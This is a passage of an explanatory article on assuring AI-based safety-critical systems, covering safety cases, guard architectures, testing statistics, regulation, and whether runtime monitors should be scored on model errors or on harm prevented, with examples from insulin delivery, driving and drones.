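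An insulin system that doesn't require meal announcements still needs a person to deal with equipment failures, and usually with exercise and sudden changes in insulin needs. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports that one participant in the dialysis trial had severe hypoglycemia during the automated period, while the algorithm was not operating. A comparison that counted only the hours when the automation was working would leave out that episode, even though users have to manage such interruptions themselves.

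## The case for judging the whole system through a safety argument

Volvo's emergency braking did well in simulations of the Uber crash in Tempe, but it was switched off on the night of the crash.

Safety assessors conclude from cases like this that nobody can rank a protection in isolation. A detector is of little use if no one responds to its alarms, as is a backup controller that depends on the failed sensor. Assessors therefore want to compare whole systems, including the people who use them, and the evidence of each system's safety.

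A safety case organises evidence into an argument for a claim, such as "this insulin system very rarely causes severe low glucose in adults who use it at home". The argument divides the claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a test, a proof or a clinical trial to support. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can look for the step that fails.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, support this approach with the record of conventional aircraft. They trace accidents of modern aircraft to safety requirements that overlooked or mishandled a hazard, and say that none resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its requirements. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements did not address a fault in a single sensor that measured the angle of the airflow. A monitor that enforced those requirements perfectly would have left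 the same gap. However, the record covers software that engineers understand in detail, so it is weaker evidence of how well the process would work for AI.

### Safe use of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, distinguish "safe AI", which means trying to make the model itself trustworthy through training and internal safeguards, from "safe use of AI", which means designing the surrounding system to stay safe when the model is wrong. They favour safe use because nobody knows in enough detail how a learned model works. They welcome better models but do not think these are enough.

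Bloomfield and Rushby's fullest account, the technical report *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), treats the AI as an untrusted component and surrounds it with guards, which are monitors that can intervene. How much a guard adds depends on where it gets its information. A conventional navigation system can tell whether an unmanned aircraft is inside its permitted airspace, so engineers can verify the whole guard. But a guard that protects pedestrians from a self-driving car usually needs AI to detect them.

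They compare architectures by how strong a safety claim each can support. The table applies the main ones to a self-driving car.

| Protection around the car's AI | Claim the safety case can support |
|---|---|
| None | No assured claim |
| A conventional emergency-braking guard with its own simple sensing | An assured claim for the hazards this guard covers, with abrupt interventions |
| A verified check on the AI's planned actions, using the AI's own picture of the road | No assured claim, because the check relies on the same perception |
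| The action check and the conventional guard together | An assured claim, probably with fewer emergency stops |
| The action check, using a picture built by two different AI perception systems | A weak claim |
| The two perception systems, the action check and the conventional guard | An assured claim, with better reason to expect few emergency stops |

The action check cannot support an assured claim by itself, even if engineers have fully verified its logic. It is still useful because it reduces how often the conventional guard has to act. Nuclear plants use similar layering, called defence in depth. The normal control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds, and a highly assured shutdown system acts if both fail. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system, but the limitation system makes expensive shutdowns rarer.

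Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example for a car. The main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency guard detects an obstacle without identifying it and would brake hard at the last moment. A middle layer that also can't identify the obstacle, but detects it earlier, could change lanes and avoid the emergency stop.

They also recommend diversity, which means using components that different teams built in different ways. Diversity probably makes a system a good deal safer, but it adds less to confidence in the safety case, because engineers cannot show that two components will fail independently and so cannot simply multiply their failure rates.

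The conventional guard is the weak point of this approach on the road. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current emergency braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. The assurance may therefore cover only some of the ways people get hurt. The guard also constrains the main system, which has to choose a worse manoeuvre when a safe one would set off the emergency brakes.

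### How much testing can show

A simple calculation shows why assessors want an argument as well as test results. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each demand, meaning each occasion when it has to act correctly, and that the demands are independent. The probability of *n* demands without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough failure-free demands to bring this probability down to 5%:

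(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a failure rate of one in a million, *n* is about three million. A single failure during the test would raise *n* to about 4.7 million.

An insulin system that sets a dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, which gives these testing times for one patient:

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free decisions needed | Time with one patient |
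|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 28.5 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 28,500 years |

With 10,000 patients, three million decisions would take about a day. But successive decisions for the same patient are similar, so they are not three million independent tests. One day would also include few illnesses or worn-out infusion sites. Bloomfield and Rushby add that testers must reproduce the real conditions of use, sample them accurately and judge every result correctly. For insulin, someone would have to judge whether each dose was right, even though its effect appears only later and mixes with those of other doses and meals.

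A failure rate of one in a million may also be too high. With 100,000 users, it would mean about 29 wrong doses a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on how wrong the doses are and what else protects the patient, neither of which the failure rate measures.

Engineers can infer more from the same tests if they already have good reason to trust the design. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that *n* hours without a failure, with no other information, give only about a 50% chance of another *n* hours without one. If engineers are already 95% confident that the system contains no faults, conservative Bayesian inference lets them expect about 10*n* more hours without a failure. An aircraft type may need to fly a billion hours over its lifetime, but perhaps only 100,000 in its first year. About 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to support the first year, and each year's experience would then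 support the next year of flying.

The safety researcher Philip Koopman has objected that this exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider the added risk acceptable if the initial risk is already tolerable. The method also requires that future conditions resemble past ones and that the initial 95% confidence has a sound basis. Engineers can get that confidence by examining a small dose limiter, but they have no comparable way to get it for a large neural network, which is the statistical reason for basing the safety claim on the guard.

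### Assurance efficacy

NASA researchers Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) have tried to express the value of a protection within a whole system. *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies* defines assurance efficacy as how much lower the operational risk from a hazard is with a mitigation in place than in the same system without it. Risk here combines the hazard's severity, its likelihood, the likelihood that it leads to an accident, and how long people are exposed to it.

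The definition applies to a mitigation in a particular architecture. The efficacy of suspending an insulin pump, for example, could depend on how early the monitor detects falling glucose, so a rating for "pump suspension" in general would mean little.

Ratings can also mislead when there is more than one hazard. Neogi and colleagues describe one mitigation that greatly reduces a single hazard and another that moderately reduces two. The table adapts their example to insulin delivery, using invented risk scores where 7 or more means a threat to life. The missed-meal alarm slightly reduces the risk of severe lows because users make fewer large, late corrections.

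| | Severe low glucose | Prolonged high glucose | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 9 | 6 | – |
| Command filter | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Missed-meal alarm | 8 | 1 | 6 |

A designer who added up the scores would wrongly choose the alarm, which has the larger total reduction but, unlike the filter, leaves a threat to life.

For this reason, Neogi and colleagues accept only a partial ordering, in which some mitigations cannot be ranked against each other. Two mitigations are incomparable if they address different hazards. They can also be incomparable if they reduce the same hazard by the same amount, but one makes it rarer and the other makes it less severe.

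Their example system is a small drone with five possible responses to danger: return to base, land at a prepared site, land at an unprepared site, land immediately or hold position. The hazards include flying out of approved airspace, coming too close to people and losing control or power. The protective software runs separately from the commercial autopilot and has four main parts:

- Safeguard, the most rigorously developed part, warns when the drone is about to break a limit, such as the edge of a no-fly zone.
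- A risk assessor estimates dangers from the battery, engine, wind and people nearby.
- An autopilot monitor checks which responses the autopilot can carry out.
- A selector chooses a response from a table that engineers fixed before the flight.

An early warning from Safeguard makes the drone hold its position while the human operator decides what to do. An urgent alert makes it land immediately. If Safeguard issues neither but the risk assessor reports a problem, the selector works out its own response and compares it with the assessor's recommendation. If the two differ, the selector's response takes priority.

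The team identified more than 90,000 possible software test cases. Of these, 472 were relevant failures, and 92 remained after the team removed duplicates. The team tested all 92 with flight logs and a simulator, fixed the errors it found and retested. Flight tests began in autumn 2021. These tests show whether the software chooses the intended response, but not how much each response reduces risk. The paper also does not rate the five responses against one another.

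Neogi and colleagues keep the measure qualitative because nobody can validate precise risk figures for systems still being designed, where rare events and unforeseen interactions may matter most. They suggest that one simple, independent mitigation may be more effective than several that need complicated logic to choose among them. They leave defining and validating such indicators to later work, so for now the concept is more useful for finding errors in a ranking than for producing a correct one.

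### A framework for assessing a design as it develops

*Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) presents a broader framework, developed largely at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. It covers ten areas of performance, including safety, resilience, security, human factors, liability and environmental impact.

At each stage of design, assessors describe the whole operation and list what can vary, from the wind to a controller's reaction time. They build critical scenarios from these variations and rate each area as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. If the evidence does not settle a rating, they record every level that remains possible. They may then collect better evidence, send the design back for changes or let it advance to the next stage.

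Stroeve and colleagues applied the framework to a prototype tool for Alicante Airport in Spain, which has one runway. The tool predicts when each aircraft will land and suggests an order for landings and take-offs. A tower controller can follow the suggestion or ignore it. In one scenario, the tool moves a departure ahead of an arrival while the controller is distracted. The controller notices the change late, and by the time they clear the departing aircraft for take-off, the arriving aircraft is close to the runway and has to abort its landing.

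The assessment covered seven of the ten areas, but not security. At the first design stage, the assessors rated five areas, and the evidence was too weak to rule out any of the three levels for any of them. By the last stage, they had ruled out "unacceptable" for safety, resilience, human factors and accountability. Responsibility and liability might still have been unacceptable, partly because a controller could be blamed for following bad advice. The assessors concluded that the tool was not ready for trials in real operations.

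The results also show why a system-level assessment needs more than favourable user reports. Controllers who tried the tool in a realistic simulator found it useful as an extra safety net. But the assessors did not know how reliably controllers would notice a wrong suggestion, and they recommended adding deliberate errors to future simulations. Without that test, nobody knows how much protection controllers provide. The landing-time model's performance in real weather was also uncertain, because it had learned from about 1,000 hours of training simulations.

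The team estimates that the simulation work took eight people 90 days, while the other methods took one to five days each. The shorter methods produced useful design changes, including training, clearer displays and a proposed indicator of how certain the tool is. But Stroeve and colleagues did not compare their framework with any other, so the case does not show that the framework leads to safer choices. They also limit it to AI that does not change during operation.

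### How a safety case would compare two insulin systems

Suppose a company has two designs for an insulin system that use the same learned model. In the filter design, a command filter limits each dose based on how much insulin is still active in the body. In the alarm design, a monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong and prompts the user to confirm doubtful doses.

The safety process that Bloomfield and Rushby describe begins before anyone chooses a protection. The team first describes the users and their surroundings, then lists the hazards: severe lows, prolonged highs, sensor errors, unannounced meals, exercise, blocked infusion sites and alarms that nobody answers. It sets the same safety requirements for both designs and checks that these requirements cover every hazard. After that, it asks what evidence each design would need.

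| Claim | Evidence for the filter design | Evidence for the alarm design |
|---|---|---|
| The protection recognises a dangerous dose | A proof, based on a model of how insulin acts in the body | Recall measured on patient records |
| The response comes in time | Tests that the filter reduces the dose before delivery | Studies of how users respond, including at night |
| The protection causes no serious new hazard | Trials showing that reduced doses do not leave glucose too high | Trials showing that users do not start ignoring alarms |
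| The system stays safe if the glucose sensor reads too high | None without a separate check on the sensor | None without a separate check on the sensor |

The filter design probably has the stronger case against severe lows, because it does not need the user to wake up. But its proof depends on the accuracy of its model of insulin action, and exercise can make that model wrong. The alarm design could be better for prolonged highs if users respond, since they may know about a meal or a blocked infusion site.

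The last row may matter more than the choice between the designs. Both designs depend on one sensor, so a separate measurement could strengthen the safety argument for each. Someone who only compared filters with monitors would have missed this improvement.

The company can also use the argument to decide what to measure after release. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. If a self-driving car's safety case assumes a one-metre gap between the car and pedestrians, repeated violations are a warning even when nobody has been hurt. For the filter design, the company could track how often the filter reduces a dose. A sudden rise might mean that the learned model has deteriorated or that patients are using the system differently.

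Comparing the designs still requires judgment. One assessor might accept the filter design despite weak evidence about prolonged highs, while another might refuse. The safety case shows what they disagree about, but someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable.

### The objection that safety cases invite confirmation bias

A developer writes a safety case to get a system approved, and people who want a particular conclusion tend to find support for it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes building a safety case as motivated reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that complacency and confirmation bias are the main hazards in assurance.

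*Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the safety argument. The developer must refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Reviewers can also build a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. Outside reviewers help too, but they usually get involved only periodically and late in development, so the search for defeaters has to start earlier.

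*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which remove a reason to believe it. Suppose the alarm design rests on the claim that users respond to alarms at night. Records of users sleeping through alarms would rebut the claim, while the discovery that the supporting study tested people only during the day would undercut it. In the Tempe case, the possibility that the operator was not watching the road was an obvious defeater for relying on her to handle emergencies.

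*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that, without a systematic process, the search for doubts can suffer from the same confirmation bias and become superficial. One remedy is the template in *Defeater Cards* (2026), which records each doubt, where it came from and which parts of the argument it affects. The template makes it harder to lose track of a doubt that someone has raised, but it cannot ensure that anyone raises the right one. That depends on giving capable people the time and independence to challenge the safety case.

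The objection also applies to the alternatives. The developer of a monitor chooses its test data, and the developer of a backup controller chooses the assumptions in its proof. A safety case that includes defeaters at least lets an opponent challenge those choices.

### What rules and standards require

In European aviation, the detailed rules for AI are still proposals. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third issue of its guidance in June 2026. Its September summary for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators still lists both as proposals (EASA, 2026). Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that the agency planned another proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

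EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and how heavily people rely on the AI. It suggests that regulators ask how an applicant will detect declining performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour after release. They should also ask whether the human's role is realistic in abnormal conditions, since EASA does not consider it enough to put a person "in the loop". For AI tools that aviation organisations use, it accepts that formal qualification may be unnecessary if something else fully and independently verifies the output. Bloomfield and Rushby take a similar view, that a good check reduces how much anyone has to trust the AI.

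For road vehicles, UL 4600 is a standard for evaluating autonomous products through a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby note its extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, so the developer must keep testing the argument against experience. ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles more generally. It also calls for an assurance argument and for safety measures during operation.

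The EU's AI Act applies across industries. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI safety components of products, such as those in robot-assisted surgery, among high-risk uses. An AI-driven insulin system would most likely count as high-risk too. Article 14 requires that people can oversee such a system effectively, including by overriding or stopping it and staying alert to the risk of over-relying on it. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness.

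These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The provisional agreement in May also included a way to limit the Act's requirements where medical device law already has equivalent ones (De Smedt, *Digital Omnibus On AI*, 2026). Under the amendment, developers no longer have to follow a Commission template when planning how to monitor products after sale (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

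In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised guidance for devices whose AI will change after approval. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. An insulin company could use such a plan to retrain its glucose model, but it would have to show in advance how it would check that the retrained model was still safe.

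These requirements specify what a developer must justify, but they do not rank filters, detectors and human supervisors or provide a formula for comparing them. The FDA clears many devices by determining whether each is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but this test compares whole products and leaves the choice of protection inside them to the manufacturer.

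## Should a monitor be scored on model errors or on harm prevented?

No regulator or standard supplies a formula for comparing monitors, so anyone who compares them has to decide what to count. Researchers who monitor AI models usually count model errors, crediting a monitor for every wrong answer it flags. Safety assessors count harm, so an error concerns them only if it can hurt someone. A monitor could score well on errors while catching only the harmless ones. For example, if an insulin model's forecast is 30 mg/dL too high, the extra insulin does little damage when the patient's glucose is 200, but it could cause a dangerous low when glucose is 85.

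### Deriving the three measures

Guerin and colleagues defined safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost broadly enough to score a monitor on either model errors or harm prevented. The shares of caught errors, missed errors and false alarms are a special case of these metrics.

The general form gives every state of the system and its surroundings two rewards. The safety reward is low when someone comes to harm, and the mission reward is high while the system does its job. A prediction influences what happens next, so its return is the sum of the rewards that follow it:

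*R* = *r*(*z*₁) + *r*(*z*₂) + … + *r*(*z*ₖ)

where *z*₁ to *z*ₖ are the states between the prediction and the end of the episode. The safety reward gives a safety return, and the mission reward gives a mission return.

The measures compare averages of these returns over the whole operational design domain. Let *S*₀ be the average safety return without a monitor, *S*ₘ the average with the monitor, and *S*ₚ the average with a perfect model. Let *M*₀ and *M*ₘ be the average mission returns without and with the monitor. Then:

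- safety gain = *S*ₘ − *S*₀
- residual hazard = *S*ₚ − *S*ₘ
- availability cost = *M*₀ − *M*ₘ

Adding the first two lines cancels *S*ₘ and leaves *S*ₚ − *S*₀, the hazard that the model's errors cause in the unmonitored system. This total does not depend on the monitor, so safety gain and residual hazard must add up to the same number for every monitor tested on the same model and data. The sum is therefore a useful check on published results.

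Suppose, using invented numbers, that an insulin system runs for eight hours overnight, or 96 five-minute intervals. The safety reward is −1 for each glucose reading below 70 mg/dL and 0 otherwise. The mission reward is 1 for each interval when the automation is in control.

| | Low readings per night | Safety return | Mission return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 6 | −6 | 96 |
| With monitor | 2 | −2 | 84 |
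| Perfect model | 1 | −1 | 96 |

The safety gain is four low readings a night, the residual hazard is one, and the availability cost is 12 intervals, or one hour. In this form, the safety gain can also be negative. If each alarm switched the pump to a fixed rate too high for the patient, the monitored system might have eight low readings a night and a safety gain of −2.

Nobody can trace every consequence of a prediction or list every situation in the domain, so engineers approximate the returns and average them over a labelled test set, which they have to assume is representative.

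The crudest approximation amounts to counting errors. It sets the safety return to 0 when the model is wrong and the monitor is silent, and the mission return to 0 when the model is right and the monitor raises an alarm. Each return is otherwise 1. Recall is then the safety gain divided by the model's error rate, and the false-positive rate is the availability cost divided by the share of correct answers.

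Guerin and colleagues point out that this approximation gives the same penalty to a car that misreads a 30 speed limit sign as a 20 and one that misreads a stop sign as a 30 limit. It also assumes that a false alarm cannot hurt anyone.

### The pedestrian and drone experiments

Guerin and colleagues then scored the same monitors both ways. In one test, in the driving simulator CARLA, a car drives along a city street and a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. A network locates pedestrians in the camera image, and the car brakes if one is in a critical zone ahead. The monitor checks the image's contrast and looks for implausible changes between frames, such as a pedestrian who appears from nowhere. Any alarm stops the car. The team ran 53 simulations of 220 frames each, using twelve kinds of image fault, such as smoke, sun flare and noise, at various strengths.

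The researchers counted errors by checking whether the network had missed a pedestrian or reported one who was not there. To count accidents, they gave each frame with a collision a safety reward of −1. They also measured how much driving time was lost because of the monitor.

The other test involved a drone that has lost track of its position over a city and must land. A network labels each pixel of a camera image as road, building, tree and so on. Software finds circular areas that appear free of roads and buildings, and selects the least hazardous. The monitor re-examines these candidates at full resolution and rejects any in which it finds a forbidden pixel. If no candidate is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The team used 70 aerial images and five altered versions of each, for a total of 420 images.

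| Test | What the team counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Model errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Pedestrian | Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone | Unsafe candidate sites | 0.805 | 0.195 | – |
| Drone | Safety of the site finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | – |

When scored on model errors, the pedestrian monitor caught 76% of the hazard with little loss of driving time. When the measure was accidents, it prevented about four out of eight but took away 80% of the driving time, because a single false alarm ended the run. A blind rule that left the car parked in a random half of the runs would also prevent about half the accidents, and it would take away no more than half the driving time.

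The set-up exaggerates both accident-based results. The simulated car stopped instantly, which overstates the monitor's safety gain, and it never resumed driving after a false alarm, which overstates the monitor's downside.

In the drone test, the main problem was that rejecting a good landing site can itself be dangerous. A site with any forbidden pixel scores 0, and a safe one scores up to 1. Suppose the network picks a lawn that scores 0.9, the monitor wrongly rejects it, and the parachute drops the drone on a road, which scores 0. The safety gain for that image is −0.9. The error count leaves out this loss because it doesn't include false alarms.

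However, the drop from 0.805 to 0.108 overstates the difference. The two error-based figures add up to 1, so if they were shares of all candidate sites, every site would have been unsafe. They are more likely shares of the unsafe sites only, which would make 0.805 the monitor's recall. The other two figures add up to 0.320, so the monitor removed about 34% of the hazard. The fairer comparison is 80% against 34%, which is still a large drop.

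These figures date from 2022 and don't show what monitors can do today. Guerin and colleagues used simple monitors and were not trying to build the best ones. Their lasting result is that the same monitor can look good or bad on the same task, depending on the returns an engineer chooses.

### Why unfamiliar inputs are a poor stand-in for errors

The usual out-of-distribution benchmarks measure only whether a monitor recognises unfamiliar inputs, not how many errors it catches or how much harm it prevents. The same four researchers tested this practice in a companion paper, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022). They simulated a perfect detector by giving it the true origin of every image, then measured how many of the network's errors it would catch.

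The test paired two networks with 27 datasets, giving 54 scenarios. Each dataset combined ordinary test images with images of unknown objects, altered images, or images manipulated to fool the network. Median recall was below 93% even with unknown objects, the easiest case, because the detector accepted every error the network made on ordinary images. Recall was lower for altered and manipulated images, and the detector also rejected many that the network had classified correctly.

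There is also no natural boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. As the team brightened a set of images in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Someone has to choose the step at which the images become out of distribution, whereas deciding whether the network was right usually requires no such choice.

The choice of score also changed how monitors compared with one another. Of the six the team tested, the box method of Henzinger and colleagues clearly had the highest recall for errors, but it did not stand out at recognising unfamiliar images. A developer who relied on the usual benchmark could therefore have passed over the monitor that missed the fewest errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a later study of how to set alarm thresholds, also scores monitors on model errors, for similar reasons.

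The same reasoning also counts against error scoring, because an error is a stand-in for harm just as an unfamiliar input is a stand-in for an error. Guérin and colleagues recommend measuring errors directly because anyone with labelled data can easily do so. The main defence of scoring monitors on errors is that harm is much harder to measure directly.

### Who has used the measures since

Later researchers have often kept the three measures but simplified the returns. Dario and colleagues scored each runway image separately, so an error three miles out counted as much as one just before touchdown.

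*Online Safety Analysis for LLMs* (2024) applies the measures to language models. It compares eight methods, including one that raises alarms at random, across eight models and seven datasets. A hazard can be an untruthful answer, a toxic continuation, a poor translation or a program that fails its tests. These are all output errors, so a poor translation counts the same whether the text is a news story or a drug label.

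The benchmark's pilot study looked at how early people could recognise bad outputs, which affects whether anyone can prevent the harm. After reading the first quarter of each output, people recognised about 88% of a sample of untruthful answers but only 8% of the faulty programs.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* comes closer to judging a monitor by the harm it prevents. It describes a monitor for a network that detects objects in road images. The monitor learns human-readable fuzzy rules about how weather, scene, time of day and image quality affect the network. It sorted the training images into ten groups by condition. The network was unreliable in two of these groups, so the researchers excluded those conditions from the operational design domain.

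They then compared the fuzzy monitor with random alarms and three other learned monitors on about 2,300 images from inside the domain. They first counted every missed object, then only hazardous misses, in which the network failed to detect a stopped car in the vehicle's path. The table leaves out two of the learned monitors.

| Monitor | Count | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
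|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | All misses | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 |
| Neural network | All misses | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 |
| Fuzzy rules | All misses | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 |
| Random alarms | Hazardous misses | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Neural network | Hazardous misses | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | Hazardous misses | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

The fuzzy monitor caught none of the hazardous misses. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have caught as many, without the 3% loss of availability. According to the paper's abstract, the fuzzy monitor gave a better increase in safety than its rivals. Its advantage was that it rarely interfered, but its safety gain was the lowest of the five on both counts.

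Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same number for all five monitors, but the sum ranges from 0.396 to 0.475 when all misses are counted and from 0.0038 to 0.0057 when only hazardous ones are. Either the monitors were tested on different images or some figures are wrong. The hazardous misses amount to only about ten images, which is too few to rank the monitors.

Even this count only approximates harm. The researchers treated every hazardous miss as a crash, but in the system they describe, a crash requires 14 consecutive misses. As a different compromise, *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes weighting each perception error by the effort needed to avoid a collision. Engineers can apply such weights to recorded data before they have a complete car to test.

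### Tests that include the response

Newer tests run the whole system. *EvoEye* (2026) evaluates monitors on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and measures how many impending collisions they detect and how many of their warnings are correct. These measures are more closely related to harm than a count of perception errors, but they leave out the car's response.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) shows how much a monitor's response can matter. It compares several protections around the same AI driver on 160 difficult simulated routes. Without protection, the car successfully completed 63.8% of the routes. All six existing or adapted methods lowered that figure, to between 46.3% and 61.3%. The method with the lowest success rate slowed the car whenever the driver's own scores suggested uncertainty. The paper's own system, which also looks for a way around the problem, reached 83.8%. Its developers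 adapted the rival methods themselves and ran each route only once, so the exact margins are uncertain.

A separate experiment in the paper added the new system's parts one at a time. Checking the driver's plans cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but it also lowered the success rate from 63.4% to 60.0%, because the car often had no alternative to stopping. Adding better perception cut collisions to 0.050 and raised the success rate to 74.0%. Adding recovery manoeuvres raised the success rate to 83.4% but almost tripled collisions, to 0.145. Whether to include the recovery manoeuvres therefore depends on whether one counts only harm or only completed routes, which is why Guerin and colleagues' definitions keep the safety and mission returns separate.

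*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) directly compared detection scores with the value of acting on an alarm. The researchers used simulated robot arms, each controlled by a single model from camera images and instructions. They saved the complete state of the robot and its model at regular points in an attempt, then restored each state several times to find out what would happen if the robot carried on or tried a scripted recovery. They ran 128,340 such continuations in total.

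The researchers evaluated 15 combinations of monitor and test setting on five conventional measures of detection and timing. Of the 75 resulting verdicts, 61 favoured the monitors. But the researchers could not establish for any combination that stopping and resetting the robot at each alarm was better overall than ignoring the monitor.

For example, one monitor raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress. In 1,000 attempts, about 137 would fail, and the monitor would catch about 121 of them. Stopping a failing attempt early saved little time, equal to about 0.09 resets. Stopping a successful one wasted time equal to about 1.24 resets, including the new attempt. The time saved would therefore offset about nine false alarms, but the monitor would raise about 63.

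The detection scores were also misleading. Every failure in the data was a timeout at step 220, so an attempt's length alone could separate failures from successes perfectly. When the team used only the early part of each attempt, this monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

The available response mattered too. In one setting, only 14 of 66 failed attempts included a point where the robot had at least an even chance of succeeding if it carried on. When the robot could also use the scripted recovery, that number rose to 34.

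However, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured wasted time, which injures nobody, so their result does not show that monitors fail to prevent injuries. If each missed failure could injure someone, many more false alarms would be worth accepting. Monitors can also help when failures are common. When the team weakened the robot's controller, one monitor reduced wasted time in three of six tests.

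### What error scores do better

Anyone with the same model, monitor and labelled images can reproduce an error score, usually with little effort. Errors are also common enough to count, with about 447 in the runway test set.

Accidents are much rarer, even in simulators. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compares several ways of running a car's object detector, each over 465 simulated drives. Collisions that braking could have prevented occurred in two drives (0.4%) with the best version and eight (1.7%) with the worst. If those two versions were equally safe, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. The paper therefore presents the experiment as a study of braking behaviour and draws no conclusion about driving safety.

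A system score also depends on more choices, including the simulator, the rewards and the response to an alarm. If the car in the pedestrian test had been able to drive on after a false alarm, the same monitor would have had a lower availability cost. Guerin and colleagues emphasise that their measures apply to one model in one operational design domain, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that simulators differ from the real world.

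Scoring the whole system does not always make a monitor look worse. Ferreira and colleagues cite a simulated taxiing test in which a set of monitors prevented every case where a network would have steered the aircraft off the runway.

Error scores are therefore best for screening. A developer can use them to drop monitors that do no better than random alarms, before paying for a simulator. The scores should still weight errors by their consequences, or screening could eliminate a monitor that catches few errors but catches the most dangerous ones. To choose among the remaining monitors, the developer needs to test the whole system, because false alarms and the system's response to alarms can reverse the ranking.

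### What evidence would settle the matter

Researchers could score a large set of monitors on both model errors and harm prevented, using the same scenarios, and compare the rankings. Developers could rely on the error score, which is easier to measure, if the rankings agreed across several models, responses and simulators, but they would need whole-system tests if the rankings often disagreed. The existing studies don't provide this comparison for physical harm. Guerin and colleagues scored only one monitor in each of their whole-system tests, and *RESCUE* measures wasted time. Software such as RTAEval, which runs different switching tests on the same scenarios, could serve as a template. Ferreira and colleagues have called for a shared benchmark that covers several kinds of autonomous system.

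The comparison would need about 4,700 independent runs per monitor, ten times as many as in *Check Your Blind Spots*, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an accident rate of 1% from one of 0.5% at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers should also set the rewards before they see any results, so that nobody can choose them to favour a particular monitor.

Simulated results would then need checking against real use. For insulin delivery, a team could rank monitors on virtual patients, once by the forecast errors they catch and once by the minutes of low glucose they prevent. If a different monitor came first in each ranking, real patients could use both monitors for several weeks each, in random order. The trial would compare how long patients' glucose was too low or too high with each monitor, and how often an alarm woke them.

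## Does a monitor's measured coverage hold when the AI changes?

Every test of a monitor uses one version of the AI, and developers often replace that version. If patients tried two insulin monitors for several weeks each, the manufacturer might retrain the glucose model before the trial ended. Developers would therefore like to measure a monitor once and keep using the result. The usual shortcut multiplies two separate measurements:

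accident rate = hazard rate × (1 − coverage)

The hazard rate is how often the primary controller creates a hazardous situation. Suppose an insulin model sets a hazardous dose in at most 1 in 1,000 decisions, and its monitor resolves at least 99% of hazards. Together, these rates imply at most 1 accident in 100,000 decisions. By the rule of three, testers could support the two rates with 3,000 hazard-free decisions and 300 staged hazards that the monitor resolves. Demonstrating the accident rate directly would take 300,000 decisions without an accident. After each retraining, testers would only have to repeat the 3,000-decision test.

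A monitor's coverage measured with one version of the AI controller may be wrong for the next version. Multiplying the controller's failure rate by the share of failures the monitor misses gives the correct failure rate for the whole system if both numbers describe the same version. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this solution "illusory".

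### Why coverage depends on the controller

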